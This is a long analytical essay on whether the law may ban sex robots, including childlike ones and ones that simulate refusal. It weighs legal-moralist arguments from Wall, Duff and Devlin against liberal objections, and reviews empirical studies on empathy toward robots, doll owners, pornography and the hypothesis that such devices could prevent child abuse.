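Wall distinguishes four things that morality is concerned with: autonomy, well-being, moral character, and the value that things such as wild places have apart from their use to us. Liberals let the criminal law protect the first and, to some extent, the second. Wall thinks that it may protect character too. Danaher reconstructs the argument on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Enforcing Morality through Criminal Law (Part Two)* (2014):

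1. If the law may promote people's well-being, it may help them to live well.
2. To live well, a person must have self-respect and must merit it.
3. To have and merit self-respect, a person must pursue worthwhile things and care about his own character.
4. So the law may promote good character.

The word "merit" matters because a manager who takes pride in bullying his staff has plenty of self-respect, but on Wall's view he is not living well. Without the merit condition, as Danaher notes, the law would have much less to correct. The first premise will not persuade libertarians who think that the law should only protect rights. And the conclusion is only a presumption, so other considerations can outweigh it.

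Danaher was "a little underwhelmed" by the argument. Even if good character is part of a good life, it is unclear why the criminal law should be used to build it. Punishing a man for the sake of his own well-being is also odd. If convicted, he could lose his job and his family's trust, which probably do more for his self-respect than the absence of a robot would. Danaher partly avoids this difficulty by suggesting fines, therapy or education, since he thinks prison would probably be disproportionate. Wall also has gentler measures in mind. His *Enforcing Morality* defends "ethical environmentalism", the deliberate effort to improve a society's ethical surroundings, and according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts rewards and the withholding of benefits as forms of enforcement.

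The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a different reason to resist laws that impose good character. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Enforcing Morality through Criminal Law (Part Three)* (2014) explains that Dworkin valued authenticity, meaning that people shape their own characters and need not accept someone else's judgement about how to live. He thought self-respect depended on it. If he is right, such laws undermine the self-respect they are supposed to support.

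Wall replies that the state influences people's characters whatever it does. If a government could reduce prostitution and knows that tolerating it will encourage bad attitudes toward sex, it "countenances" those attitudes by doing nothing. Danaher accepts this but observes that a ban still removes an option. He adds that we do not mind the law removing some options, such as committing murder. That example does not help Wall much, because murder has a victim, and the question is whether the state may remove an option for the sake of the chooser's own character.

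Danaher also suggests that a ban could increase the autonomy of someone with a compulsive desire that he would rather not act on. This may be true of some users, but it would justify offering them treatment before it justified prosecuting them.

Anders Sandberg raised a more basic doubt in his comments on Danaher's summary, writing that "one person's moral corrosion is another person's catharsis". He also imagined a user who prefers robots to people and is aroused by the fact that the robot is only running software. Danaher granted that such a person would need a different analysis, but said he would be suspicious if that person also insisted on a robot that looked like a child or simulated refusal. This seems a fair reply, and it means that the user's preference for machines counts in favour of keeping ordinary robots legal.

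For private use, Wall's theory gives no reason to ban ordinary adult robots, since there is no convincing reason to think they damage anyone's character. It does create a presumption against robots that simulate refusal, but only if using them makes the user worse. If the robot merely reveals a cruelty he already has, banning it does not protect his character. The same condition applies to childlike devices, and it is hardest to meet when someone uses the device because he is determined to leave children alone, which is a good reason.

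### Wrongs that are the public's business

Duff starts with what citizens have a right to hold one another to account for, rather than with the user's character. He imagines disapproving of his students' taste in newspapers. It might be good if they read better ones, but before the university bans tabloids from the campus shop, someone has to show that its students' reading is the university's business. In the same way, a state that wants to ban some conduct has to show that the conduct belongs to the life that citizens share.

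If it does, Duff sets three conditions for having a good reason to criminalise it:

1. The conduct is morally wrong.
2. It calls for a collective response, and the state should not leave it to individuals to sue.
3. There is good reason for that response to focus on the wrong and publicly condemn it.

Even then, other considerations may weigh against a criminal law, such as the need to repair harm or keep the peace. Duff calls this moralism modest because most wrongs never become candidates for punishment. Michael Moore holds the more ambitious view that every moral wrong gives the state some reason to punish. He relies on the value of liberty and on the practical drawbacks of punishment to prevent absurd results. Thaysen (2017), in *Infidelity and the Possibility of a Liberal Legal Moralism*, argues that these limits are not enough and that Moore's theory would make infidelity a crime.

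Duff's examples of public wrongs include "extreme" pornography that presents the humiliation or torture of one sex or group as a source of sexual pleasure. He thinks it can be a public wrong even in someone's home, because it denies the moral status of the people it depicts. Danaher argues that robotic rape is similar, because sexual violence is still a problem in society and a man who enjoys imitating it fails to relate to the people around him as he should.

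If using an ordinary adult robot is not wrong, that use fails Duff's first condition. Using a robot that simulates refusal plausibly meets the first and perhaps the second, since Duff says a collective response may be appropriate precisely because there is no individual victim who could sue. The third condition is harder to meet. Danaher cites the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who thinks the law can improve a society's sexual morality, for example by helping to ensure that refusals "are actually heard as refusals". But Green is hoping for an effect on real women. If the robot has no effect on anyone, the case for public condemnation has to rest on the value of calling a wrong a wrong, and criminal trials are an expensive and painful way to do that.

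Childlike devices come closest to meeting all three conditions. Children cannot campaign or sue on their own behalf, and protecting their standing is a clear example of a shared responsibility. In *Regulated or Not, Here I Come*, a law dissertation on New Zealand, Atkinson (2020) similarly finds no case for criminalising ordinary robots but several plausible grounds for criminalising childlike ones and those that simulate rape.

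On Duff's approach, it is hard to explain why contempt that nobody else sees should be the public's business. Someone who writes in a locked diary that women are worthless also denies their moral status, but few people would prosecute him. A defender could say that acting out a rape is a much more serious denial than writing a sentence. That is probably true, but the boundary is then a matter of degree, and legislators would have to decide how serious private contempt must be before the law prohibits it.

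### The argument from corpses

Danny Scoccia argues that most liberals are already moralists. His main example, as Danaher reports, is the law against desecrating corpses, which liberals generally want to keep. Suppose a mortuary worker mutilates the body of a man who had no family or friends, and nobody ever finds out. The corpse feels nothing, so if the law may punish the worker, liberals must either find a victim or accept that immorality alone can sometimes justify a ban.

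Even when a dead person has living relatives, it is unconvincing to call them the victims when the body is abused. A post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses reports that a man had abused bodies in a hospital mortuary, and considers whether the relatives' distress was the only problem. If it were, the real wrongdoers would be the investigators who told them. Public disgust faces the same objection, since people can be disgusted only by what they hear about.

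The dead man himself is a better candidate for a victim. Feinberg's account of harm to the dead covers him if, like most people, he cared what would happen to his body. A moralist could change the example so that the man had left a note giving anyone permission to do as they liked with his body. A liberal could reply that his permission removes the wrong, as it does when someone leaves her body to a medical school. If people still want to punish the worker, the liberal has to tell them they are mistaken. That reply is uncomfortable but not obviously wrong, so the example does not refute liberalism.

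The law is also less settled than Scoccia's argument might suggest. In *A Grave Offence*, Jones (2018) wrote that the criminal law of England and Wales could not deal with the desecration of corpses, although sexual penetration of a corpse was already a serious offence. The paper opens with the case of Habiba Mohammed, a Muslim woman whose body was found in a hospital morgue in 2003 covered in rashers of bacon. Jones proposes a new offence based on disrespect for the corpse as a symbol of a person who once lived.

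Even if Jones is right, the argument does not transfer easily to robots, because a corpse is the remains of a particular person and most robots represent nobody in particular. The closest parallel is a robot that copies a real woman, living or dead, and in that case a liberal can already point to a victim. To justify banning childlike devices or robots that simulate refusal, a moralist must also claim that disrespect for a whole group is enough to warrant a ban, even when it is expressed in private. The corpse example gives that claim some support by suggesting that symbols can matter, but it doesn't establish the claim.

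### Users who think the robot is human

Criminal law already punishes some people who hurt nobody. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person in England and Wales is guilty of an attempt if he intends to commit a serious offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. He can be guilty even if the offence was impossible. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had mistaken harmless vegetable matter for an illegal drug. To do so, it overruled its decision from the year before, which had cleared a woman who bought a video recorder she wrongly believed was stolen.

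Suppose a man at a party goes into a dark bedroom and has sex with what he takes to be an unconscious woman, but it is actually a doll. By the same reasoning, he may be guilty of attempted rape, because his guilt depends on what he believed and intended. Danaher mentions a related case in which the Dutch branch of the charity Terre des Hommes used a realistic computer-generated girl, known as Sweetie, in online chat rooms to expose men seeking sexual contact with children. The men believed she was a real child.

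Liberals can accept convictions for impossible attempts. Someone who fails to rape a woman only because he made a mistake is dangerous, and he attempted a crime that harms people. Impossible attempts therefore show that the law may punish an act that happens to have no victim, but not that it may punish an act merely for being immoral.

They also cover very few of the people who use sex robots. A typical owner knows that his robot is a machine, because he chose it from a catalogue, paid thousands of dollars for it and has to plug it in. He may imagine that it is a person, but he is not attempting rape, just as an actor who stabs a colleague with a retractable knife is not attempting murder. A user could mistake a robot for a person only in bad light, or if the robot were far more convincing than any on sale in 2026. Danaher introduces his argument with the mistaken user because that user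 and the typical owner may both have a defective character. But only the mistaken user intends to rape someone, and the state can convict him without banning robots, because the law of attempts already applies to him.

### The laws against homosexuality

States have used moralism to persecute people who had done nothing wrong. In 1952 an English court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a relationship with another man, and he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. Five years later, a committee chaired by Sir John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop punishing sex between consenting men in private. *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* (1990) records that the committee denied the law had any duty "to concern itself with immorality as such".

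The judge Patrick Devlin attacked this claim in a 1959 lecture. He argued that shared moral beliefs hold a society together, so a society may defend them by law, much as it defends itself against treason. He identified those beliefs from the reactions of ordinary people, including disgust. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, replied that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when their sexual morality changes.

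According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people mistakenly remember Devlin as a defender of the laws against gay sex. Devlin believed that society had a presumptive right to punish gay sex but that individual freedom outweighed it, whereas freedom did not outweigh the case against cruelty to animals. This was a fragile protection for gay men, since it depended on how many people abhorred them and how strongly. For years, many philosophers, including Jeffrie Murphy, thought that Hart had won his debate with Devlin, but Murphy later wrote that moralism "retains some philosophical power".

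Wall and Duff can say that they avoid Devlin's mistake, because their theories are about what is really wrong and not about what disgusts the public. Danaher insists on the same distinction and asks what the best available moral theories condemn. On this understanding, the laws against gay sex were never justified, because gay sex was never wrong. But a legislator in 1952 could only act on what he believed was wrong. He could have said sincerely, and quoted Kant in support, that homosexuality ruined a man's character and self-respect, as Wall's argument requires, or that it was a public matter that deserved condemnation, as Duff's requires.

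A moralist can reply that people abused the harm principle too, for instance by claiming that gay men corrupted the young, and that any principle gives bad results when its users rely on false premises. This reply has merit, but evidence can expose a false claim about harm. It is much harder to disprove a claim that an act is wrong although it affects nobody. So a moral argument for a ban should have to meet a higher standard than sincerity or popularity.

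A defender of moralism could set that standard by looking at what the conduct imitates. Rape and child abuse are wrong because of what they do to their victims, which people can recognize without relying on religion or disgust. The law might restrict victimless conduct only if it imitates a serious crime of this kind for pleasure. Consensual gay sex imitates no crime, so this limit would protect it, along with masturbation and the use of an ordinary adult sex robot. The law could still restrict childlike devices and robots that simulate refusal.

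The limit still allows the law to prohibit too much. It seems to cover couples who act out a rape by agreement, although Mulert would answer that their consent and the boundaries they set cancel the disrespect. It also seems to cover shooting games, unless a defender can show that players enjoy something other than the imitation of murder.

Moralists also disagree about how privacy should limit the law. Devlin and Moore weigh it against the wrong. Duff excludes private wrongs from the start, but he is willing to count extreme pornography at home as a public wrong, so this exclusion may not protect the owner of a robot that simulates refusal. In *Bowers v Hardwick*, the 1986 American case of a man arrested for having gay sex in his own bedroom, the lawyer Laurence Tribe said that the question was not what Hardwick was doing there but what the State of Georgia was doing there. A moralist who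 accepts this point can aim the law at manufacturers and sellers instead, an option that Danaher recommends considering. On this view, using the robot would still be wrong, and the state would leave it alone only because policing it would intrude on the home. That reason does not apply to factories and shops.

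## What experiments and surveys show about robots and their users

Many arguments about sex robots depend on claims about what people think and do. Danaher infers a defect of character partly from the fact that most people recoil from simulated cruelty. Sparrow relies on how the public would interpret a robot, and Richardson predicts that owners will treat women worse. Philosophers rarely test such claims, and psychologists have written comparatively little about robots' moral standing. Of the works Harris and Anthis reviewed, 82 had lead authors in philosophy or ethics and 20 had lead authors in psychology.

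Psychologists know a fair amount about how people react when someone mistreats a robot, but much less about how sex robots affect their owners.

### Watching someone mistreat a robot

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed people two videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. In one, a person treated the robot kindly, and in the other, a person tortured it. Participants were more physiologically aroused during the torture video. Afterwards they reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and expressed concern for the robot. Some had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand, but this made no difference.

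Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that there were 40 volunteers and that the robot made crying and choking noises when abused. These noises make the result harder to interpret, because some of the distress may have come from the sound alone, just as a recording of a screaming baby can upset people who know it is a recording.

In a second experiment, the same team scanned the brains of 14 volunteers and added videos of someone mistreating a human or a green box. *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) reports that violence against the human produced more activity in the right limbic system, which is involved in emotion, than violence against the robot.

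Suzuki and his team recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 students as they looked at photographs of human and robot hands. In some photographs a knife cut a finger, and in others the knife was a short distance away. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the painful scenes produced a stronger response than the harmless ones, whether the hand was human or robotic. This difference was large (partial eta squared 0.68, where 1 is the maximum). Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the difference was clear only for human hands.

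Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective. They found a clear effect for human hands and no clear effect for robot hands, but this does not show that the two effects differ. Their direct test of that difference was inconclusive (p = 0.079), as they acknowledge. Their robot hand also had the same basic shape as a human hand, and they included no pictures of a knife cutting something like an empty glove. The students may simply have been reacting to a blade going into something that looked like a finger.

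In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026), thirty-nine students saw pictures of ten human and ten robot faces, with or without a needle piercing the skin or casing. They rated how much pain each face was feeling while a cap of light sensors estimated blood oxygen at the front of their brains. The students rated the human faces as being in more pain than the robot faces even when there was no needle, and adding the needle raised both ratings by about the same amount.

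The brain measurements showed no difference between responses to humans and responses to robots. They also showed no overall difference between pictures with a needle and pictures without one, so the method may not have detected empathy for either. The results therefore don't establish that the brain treats robot pain and human pain alike.

The wording of the questions matters too. Before the main experiment, Chin and colleagues asked 63 adults online to describe what each face was feeling. For the faces with needles, they wrote "pain" 179 times about robots and 167 times about humans. This is not strong evidence that people think robots suffer, because someone asked what a robot is feeling will probably name a feeling even if she thinks the robot has none.

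Sympathy does not always stop people from hurting a robot. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving a man increasingly strong electric shocks, and in the best-known version about two-thirds continued to the maximum. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* describes a later experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues put a robot in the man's place, and every participant gave the maximum shock.

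People can still disapprove of such behaviour when someone else does it. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed participants 16 video clips of violence and abuse and found no significant difference between how they judged the morality of abusing a human and of abusing a robot. Viewers may have thought the robot mattered as much as the human, or they may have been judging the attacker, who seems cruel for beating anything that looks hurt. The second explanation fits Danaher's argument about character and does not require anyone to think the robot is a victim.

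### Which machines people care about

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, studied which features of a machine make people think it is wrong to harm it. Each of 1,163 American adults, recruited online, saw 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and chose the one in each pair that it would be more wrong to harm. The researchers varied the descriptions at random to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a being.

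| Feature of the artificial being | Compared with | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements to a great extent | Not at all | 23.7 percentage points |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | No body | 15.9 |
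| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | 12.2 |
| Exists for social companionship | Exists for entertainment | 11.5 |
| Communicates in human language to a great extent | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | 10.6 |
| Runs a very complex program | Not at all complex | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | 8.4 |

Makers of sex robots already try to give them several of these features, including a humanlike body, cooperation and a display of emotion. People may therefore come to feel protective toward the robots well before there is any reason to think the robots can suffer. A seller can also present the same device as a companion or as entertainment, so if the finding about purpose carries over to real products, advertising could affect how much people think the device matters.

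The percentages do not measure how many people think it is wrong to harm a machine, because even a participant who believed that anyone may smash any robot had to choose one from each pair. Ladak and colleagues note that their sample was not nationally representative and that the choices were hypothetical. Participants also read descriptions of robots rather than meeting any.

That last point may matter a great deal for humanlike bodies. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, a 2023 review, mentions evidence that people may feel less empathy for an almost perfect copy of a human than for a more machinelike robot. Readers may picture a "human-like physical body" as more appealing than the heavy, stiff-faced devices on sale in 2026.

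A similar pattern appears when American adults judge stories about the sexual assault of an artificially intelligent robot. How wrong they think the assault is varies with the robot's mental capacities and its role in people's lives.

### Why a perceived victim may not be a real one

All these experiments measure observers' reactions. Pleo whimpers because its makers gave it sensors and a set of sounds, and a viewer's racing heart is not evidence of whether the toy feels anything.

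People may also see a mind in something because they already believe someone is wronging it. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* reports research by the psychologist Adrian Ward in which participants attributed more mental capacity to a robot or a corpse if they read that someone had deliberately harmed it. Ward suggests that people sense a wrong and assume that "someone must be there to receive that wrong". A corpse has no experiences, so in that case the assumption is false.

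This makes it circular to argue that using a robot is wrong because people see the robot as a victim, since they may see a victim only because the act already strikes them as wrong. It is also a problem for the relational view, which holds that a being's moral standing depends on how people relate to it. If people see more of a mind in a robot when someone attacks it, and relate to it accordingly, then abusing the robot would help give it the standing that makes the abuse wrong.

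Observers can make the opposite mistake too. In the same research, participants read about a woman called Sharon whose boss either behaved normally or physically abused her. Those who read about the abuse thought she had less capacity to feel pain than the other participants did. People's failure to see a victim is therefore not good evidence that there isn't one, either. Whether a robot can be a victim depends on its nature, so arguments about sentience and design matter more than polls.

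The experiments give some support to Danaher's claim that people resist simulated cruelty. But watching a stranger torture a toy is different from choosing a robot, paying for it and using it in private. None of these experiments shows whether people who buy robots that simulate refusal ever felt that resistance, or what a lack of it would indicate about them.

### How people judge sex with a robot

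Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues (2020), in *Moral psychology of sex robots*, gave visitors to a Helsinki library a short story set in 2035, in which a 30-year-old man on a business trip pays for services at a brothel. In some versions the brothel's sign says all the workers are real women, and in others it says customers cannot tell the robots from real women. The man is either single or married. Each of the 172 participants read one version and rated the man and his behaviour on scales from 1 to 7.

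Participants condemned the man less if he paid for sex with a robot rather than a human. The estimated difference was 0.57 points for judgments of his character and 0.78 points for judgments of his actions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the latter ran from 0.12 to 1.44, so the true difference could be trivial or fairly large. The researchers then ran a larger study with 260 people at a university library, in which the customer could also be a woman. They concluded that people judge paying for a robot less harshly than paying for a human, especially if the customer is married. People were also unsure whether using a robot counts as infidelity.

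We would expect these results if people think that a human sex worker can be wronged and a robot cannot. They don't show that people find sex with a robot acceptable, because the experiment compared it with buying sex from a human, which many people strongly condemn. People might rate a story about a man who keeps a robot at home differently. The brothel robot also gave no sign of refusal, so the experiment didn't test how people judge the robots that worry Danaher most.

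In the first study, women condemned the customer more than men did. This difference disappeared once Koverola and colleagues accounted for people's attitudes to casual sex and their interest in science fiction. People who cared more about preventing harm judged more harshly, as did people who cared more about purity. The link with purity looked stronger when the worker was a robot, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.07).

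If larger studies confirmed the link with purity, the finding would matter to the dispute about legal moralism, because it would suggest that part of the public's opposition to sex robots comes from a sense that they are unclean or degrading. Such opposition might continue even if everyone agreed that nobody was hurt. Danaher says the law should not rely on reactions of this kind. The finding would not show that his own argument relies on them, but it would be a reason to be careful about treating public support for a ban as evidence that the conduct is wrong.

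Public disapproval also depends on the user's sex. *Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people felt more disgust at men who used sex toys, chatbots or robots than at women who did the same. The gap was wider for more humanlike technology. The device itself can't explain this difference, because a robot is no more of a victim when a man uses it. People may suspect that a man's use reflects worse attitudes than a woman's, which would be a moral criticism, or they may think that he has failed to find a partner, which would not.

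### What people say they would do

*Are We Ready for Sex Robots?* (2016) describes itself as the first exploratory survey of public opinion on the subject. It asked people what they thought sex robots could do and how they would classify sex with one. By 2020, according to Koverola and colleagues, the share of people who said they were ready to try a sex robot ranged from under 10 percent in some later surveys to over 80 percent in others.

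A range this wide suggests that the surveys did not measure one stable attitude. A robot that walks and talks like a film character is very different from a doll with a moving head, and few respondents have seen either. The respondents also vary between surveys. *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, a 2020 experiment on how men and women perceive sex robots and robots for platonic love, recruited 163 women and 114 men through social media and e-mail. Their average age was 27, and 68 percent were students. They were shown the sex robot only through a written description and a photograph of an artificial-looking man or woman.

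People can also say yes to such a question without spending any money. One maker's low monthly sales better indicate how many people want the current devices, although they exclude other companies' customers and people who would buy a cheaper or more capable model.

PsyPost's *Sexist men show a greater interest in robosexuality study finds* reports a link between sexist attitudes and interest in sex with robots. The study measured interest, not the effects of using a robot, so supporters of a ban can't cite it as evidence that robots encourage sexism. At most, it suggests that some of the first customers will be men who already think badly of women. Robots could make matters worse by reinforcing these men's attitudes, or better if the men spend less time with women as a result. The researcher said that others should repeat the study on a larger scale before anyone draws policy conclusions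 from it.

### What doll owners report

Because so few people own sex robots, researchers have mostly turned to owners of sex dolls to study real users, but there is little research on dolls either. In *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, Döring, Mohseni and Walter (2020) searched for academic publications from 1993 to 2019 and found only 29 on sex dolls, compared with 98 on sex robots. Only 32 of the publications on robots were peer-reviewed.

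Sex doll owners often say that their doll is more than a sexual device. Mitchell Langcaster-James and Gillian Bentley surveyed 83 owners in 2018, and some described their dolls as companions. *Human–Robot Interaction and Sexbots*, a systematic review from 2020, lists companionship, friendship and fantasy among the uses of dolls and robots. These findings fit the common picture of the lonely owner, but they don't show whether the doll relieves his loneliness or prolongs it. A man who talks to his doll every evening may feel better than he would alone, but he may also have less reason to go out.

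The psychologist Craig Harper and colleagues compared 158 doll owners with 135 people who did not own a doll. The owners were more likely to see women as unknowable and the world as dangerous, and they had lower sexual self-esteem. They did not report a greater inclination toward sexual aggression. The study therefore gives some support to the worry that owners have a distorted view of women, but none to the fear that they are unusually violent.

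It cannot show that dolls caused either result. A man who finds women baffling and doubts his own attractiveness has an obvious reason to buy a doll, so his attitudes may well have come first. To find out, researchers could question people before they buy a doll and again a year or two later. Better still, they could recruit people who want a doll, randomly choose who receives one immediately and who waits six months, and compare the two groups just before the wait ends.

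Recruitment is another problem, because researchers usually find owners through online forums, which attract people who are enthusiastic about their dolls. Someone who threw a doll away out of shame, or whose marriage ended because of one, is unlikely to be there. The results may therefore describe contented owners better than owners in general.

Owners also have reasons to give answers that make them look good. Many know that campaigners want to ban their dolls, and it is easy to tell what a question about aggression toward women is meant to measure. Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to look good but don't remove it. Reports from current or former partners would help, though many owners have no partner to ask. These surveys cover owners of dolls that resemble adults, and studies of people who own childlike dolls involve a different population and different risks.

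These findings may not apply to robots, because a robot can agree with its user, flatter him or simulate refusal, while a doll's owner has to imagine everything it says. Doll owners should already show any harm that comes from owning a body shaped like a woman's, but studies of them would miss any harm that comes from using a machine that rewards the user for ignoring what it says.

### Claims about health

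In 2018 the doctors Chantal Cox-George and Susan Bewley reviewed claims about sex robots and health. Supporters had suggested that robots could make sex safer, help people with sexual problems and prevent sexual offences. Critics feared that robots would worsen attitudes to women. Cox-George and Bewley looked for studies with data on the health effects of using sex robots and found none. They advised doctors not to use the robots in treatment until someone had tested the supposed benefits.

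This review found no data on the harms or benefits of sex robots, though some critics cite it as though it had found harm. The lack of data is a good reason for a clinic not to prescribe a robot, since a doctor should have evidence that a treatment works. It is a weaker reason to stop a healthy adult from buying one, because people buy many things that nobody has shown to be good for them.

If only one person uses a sex robot and cleans it properly, it cannot pass on an infection from anyone else. It reduces infections overall only if its owner has less sex with other people as a result. In a brothel, customers who share a robot could infect one another through it. Claims about loneliness or anxiety are harder to judge without data, since a robot might help with either for a month and make it worse over several years.

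Later reviews have organised the discussion without settling these questions. *Human–Robot Interaction and Sexbots* reports positive therapeutic uses in the literature, along with negative consequences and a male bias in design. But researchers' descriptions of therapeutic uses don't show that patients improved. After the 2018 review, Harper and colleagues compared the psychology of doll owners with that of other people. Because they did so at a single time, the comparison can't show whether the dolls made anyone healthier or less healthy.

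### What research on pornography can add

With so little direct evidence, both sides turn to pornography, which researchers have studied in three main ways.

In a typical laboratory experiment, an assistant insults a male student, who then watches a film clip and decides how strong an electric shock or how loud a noise to give the assistant. In 1995 Mike Allen and colleagues combined the results of 33 such experiments. Pictures of nudity reduced aggression afterwards, whereas films of non-violent sex increased it and films of violent sex increased it more. Because the researchers decided who watched what, the differences cannot be due to aggressive men choosing violent films. But pressing a button in a laboratory with a researcher's permission is very different from assaulting someone, and the experiments measure a mood that may pass within the hour.

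In 2016, Paul Wright and colleagues combined 22 surveys of real behaviour from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression. The average correlation was about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was stronger for verbal aggression, such as pressuring someone into sex, than for physical aggression. Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley later analysed 59 studies and found no link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak one for violent pornography. The better-designed studies were less likely to find an effect.

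The two analyses disagree partly because they included different studies and partly because they treated other influences differently. Pornography appears to have a large effect if researchers ignore the possibility that hostile men watch more of it. The effect shrinks when they adjust for hostility, but this adjustment could hide real harm if pornography helped make the men hostile. The psychologist Neil Malamuth has argued that pornography matters mainly for men who are already at high risk of aggression, which would help explain why the average effect across all men is small.

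Population trends seem to point the other way. Berl Kutchinsky examined Denmark, Sweden, West Germany and the United States between 1964 and 1984, when pornography became much easier to obtain. Rape did not increase more than non-sexual violence in any of the four countries. This makes it hard to believe that pornography greatly increases rape across a society. These trends can't rule out a smaller effect, because policing and women's willingness to report rape changed during the same years. They also can't show that pornography prevented rapes.

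It is unclear how much of this applies to robots. Physical contact might make a robot's effect stronger than a film's, as Danaher suspects, but a robot also takes up space and costs thousands of dollars, while pornography is free on any phone. Population statistics won't help for a long time, because the effect of a few hundred robots on a national crime rate would be too small to detect.

Ferguson and Hartley found no link between non-violent pornography and aggression, and a weak link for violent pornography. An ordinary adult robot resembles non-violent pornography, while a robot that simulates refusal is closer to violent pornography. If the pattern also held for robots, it would give some support to treating the two kinds differently, though the laboratory experiments suggest that non-violent material is not entirely harmless either.

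None of these studies followed people who used a sex robot and measured how they later treated other people. The empathy experiments used photographs, videos and toys, and the moral judgement experiments used stories. The surveys covered doll owners, and the pornography research covered films and pictures. Any claim that sex robots make men more or less dangerous to women is therefore an extrapolation from studies of other things. Danaher and colleagues say that caution here means starting with more research and close observation, not with a ban.

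## The claim that childlike robots could prevent abuse

In July 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that childlike robots could help to treat people who are sexually attracted to children, much as methadone helps to treat people addicted to heroin. Methadone is an opioid that eases patients' cravings when they take measured doses under supervision, so they have less reason to buy heroin. Arkin suggested that a childlike robot could similarly give a patient a substitute for abusing a child.

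If this prevention hypothesis is true, a ban on childlike devices could make some children less safe. If it is false, a ban does not have this effect, and if the devices make their users more dangerous, a ban protects children. The devices might also make some users less dangerous and others more so.

Even proof that the devices prevent abuse would not justify selling them in shops. They could be supplied under supervision, as methadone is through clinics. Danaher accepts that such proof would be a good reason to relax a ban, but he would expect the law to restrict the devices to licensed facilities and selected therapists, for use as part of a wider treatment.

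### The condition on Danaher's case for a ban

In his 2019 article, Danaher argues that there is a prima facie case for restricting childlike devices, one that stands unless something outweighs it. This case combines his argument about the user's character with caution about unknown effects. Protecting children could outweigh it, just as most people accept a lie if it does enough good.

Nobody has shown that the devices protect children, so Danaher asks whether anyone should try to find out. Trials would use time and money that could go to other good causes. Before any trial, he therefore wants a plausible account of how the device would work and a realistic prospect of telling whether it had worked. An inventor who seeks funding for a perpetual motion machine but lets nobody see the designs or check the results offers neither. Danaher thinks the prevention hypothesis is less hopeless than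 this, but he doubts that it meets either condition.

### Whether a substitute could work

One reason to doubt that childlike robots could prevent abuse is that using them would contradict current treatment. According to Danaher, most experts think that attraction to children is lifelong and that patients can only learn to manage it. Therapists discourage patients from acting on the attraction in any form, and use cognitive behavioural therapy or drugs that suppress desire. The German Dunkelfeld project has used this approach since 2005, and its organisers report that it can be effective.

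The evidence for this treatment is weaker than Danaher suggests. *Child-like sex dolls* (Desbuleux and Fuss, 2024) cites a study that followed patients for six years after therapy, in which 85.7 percent said they had committed new or additional sexual offences. Of these, 95.8 percent had used images of abuse and 4.2 percent, or just under 4 percent of everyone in the study, had abused a child. The study had no control group, so we can't conclude that the therapy failed, since the men might have done worse without it. But the figures make it harder to reject an alternative just because it departs from current practice.

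Danaher also doubts the psychology behind the hypothesis, which seems to assume that an urge builds up until a person releases it, so that a harmless release prevents a harmful one. Experiments on anger mostly contradict this. In one, people who hit a punching bag while imagining someone who had angered them were then more likely to punish that person when they had the chance. Danaher infers that repeating a behaviour strengthens it.

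However, sexual desire may not work like anger. A childlike device could reduce desire for a few hours but strengthen it over several years, just as someone who eats dessert every night is less hungry afterwards but may come to want it every night. We can't tell from the experiments on anger which effect would matter more.

Moen and Sterri conclude that access to substitutes "will result in less adult-child sex". Danaher reports that they rely on research about child pornography: a survey in which paedophiles said it reduced their urges, a study that found no clear causal link between it and sex crime, data on reoffending, and national statistics in which greater availability was not associated with more offences.

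Danaher replies that all this evidence is indirect and that the argument omits studies that point the other way. For example, about 30 percent of people convicted of possessing abuse images had also sexually abused a child in person. The national statistics are also hard to interpret, because crime in general was falling in many countries and much child abuse goes unreported. These objections seem right, though the 30 percent figure doesn't show that images lead to abuse in person, since that abuse may have come first.

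### The fear that devices make abuse more likely

Many people who work in child protection fear the opposite effect. In *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls*, a review of the evidence for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Brown and Shelling (2019) describe two ways a doll might increase the danger to children. Through escalation, a person who already views abuse images might move on to a doll and then to a child, with each step making the next easier. Through desensitisation, he might come to see abuse as normal, because a doll never shows the distress that would remind him of the harm.

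In one study the review mentions, people who had committed image offences were more likely than contact offenders to see children as sexual beings. The researchers thought fantasy sustained this belief, whereas contact offenders knew what abuse was really like. A silent doll, or a robot that gave only positive responses, could sustain the same fantasy. Brown and Shelling also worry that offenders could use childlike dolls to persuade a child that sexual activity is normal. They found one Australian case in which an offender used an adult doll in this way, but none involving a childlike doll.

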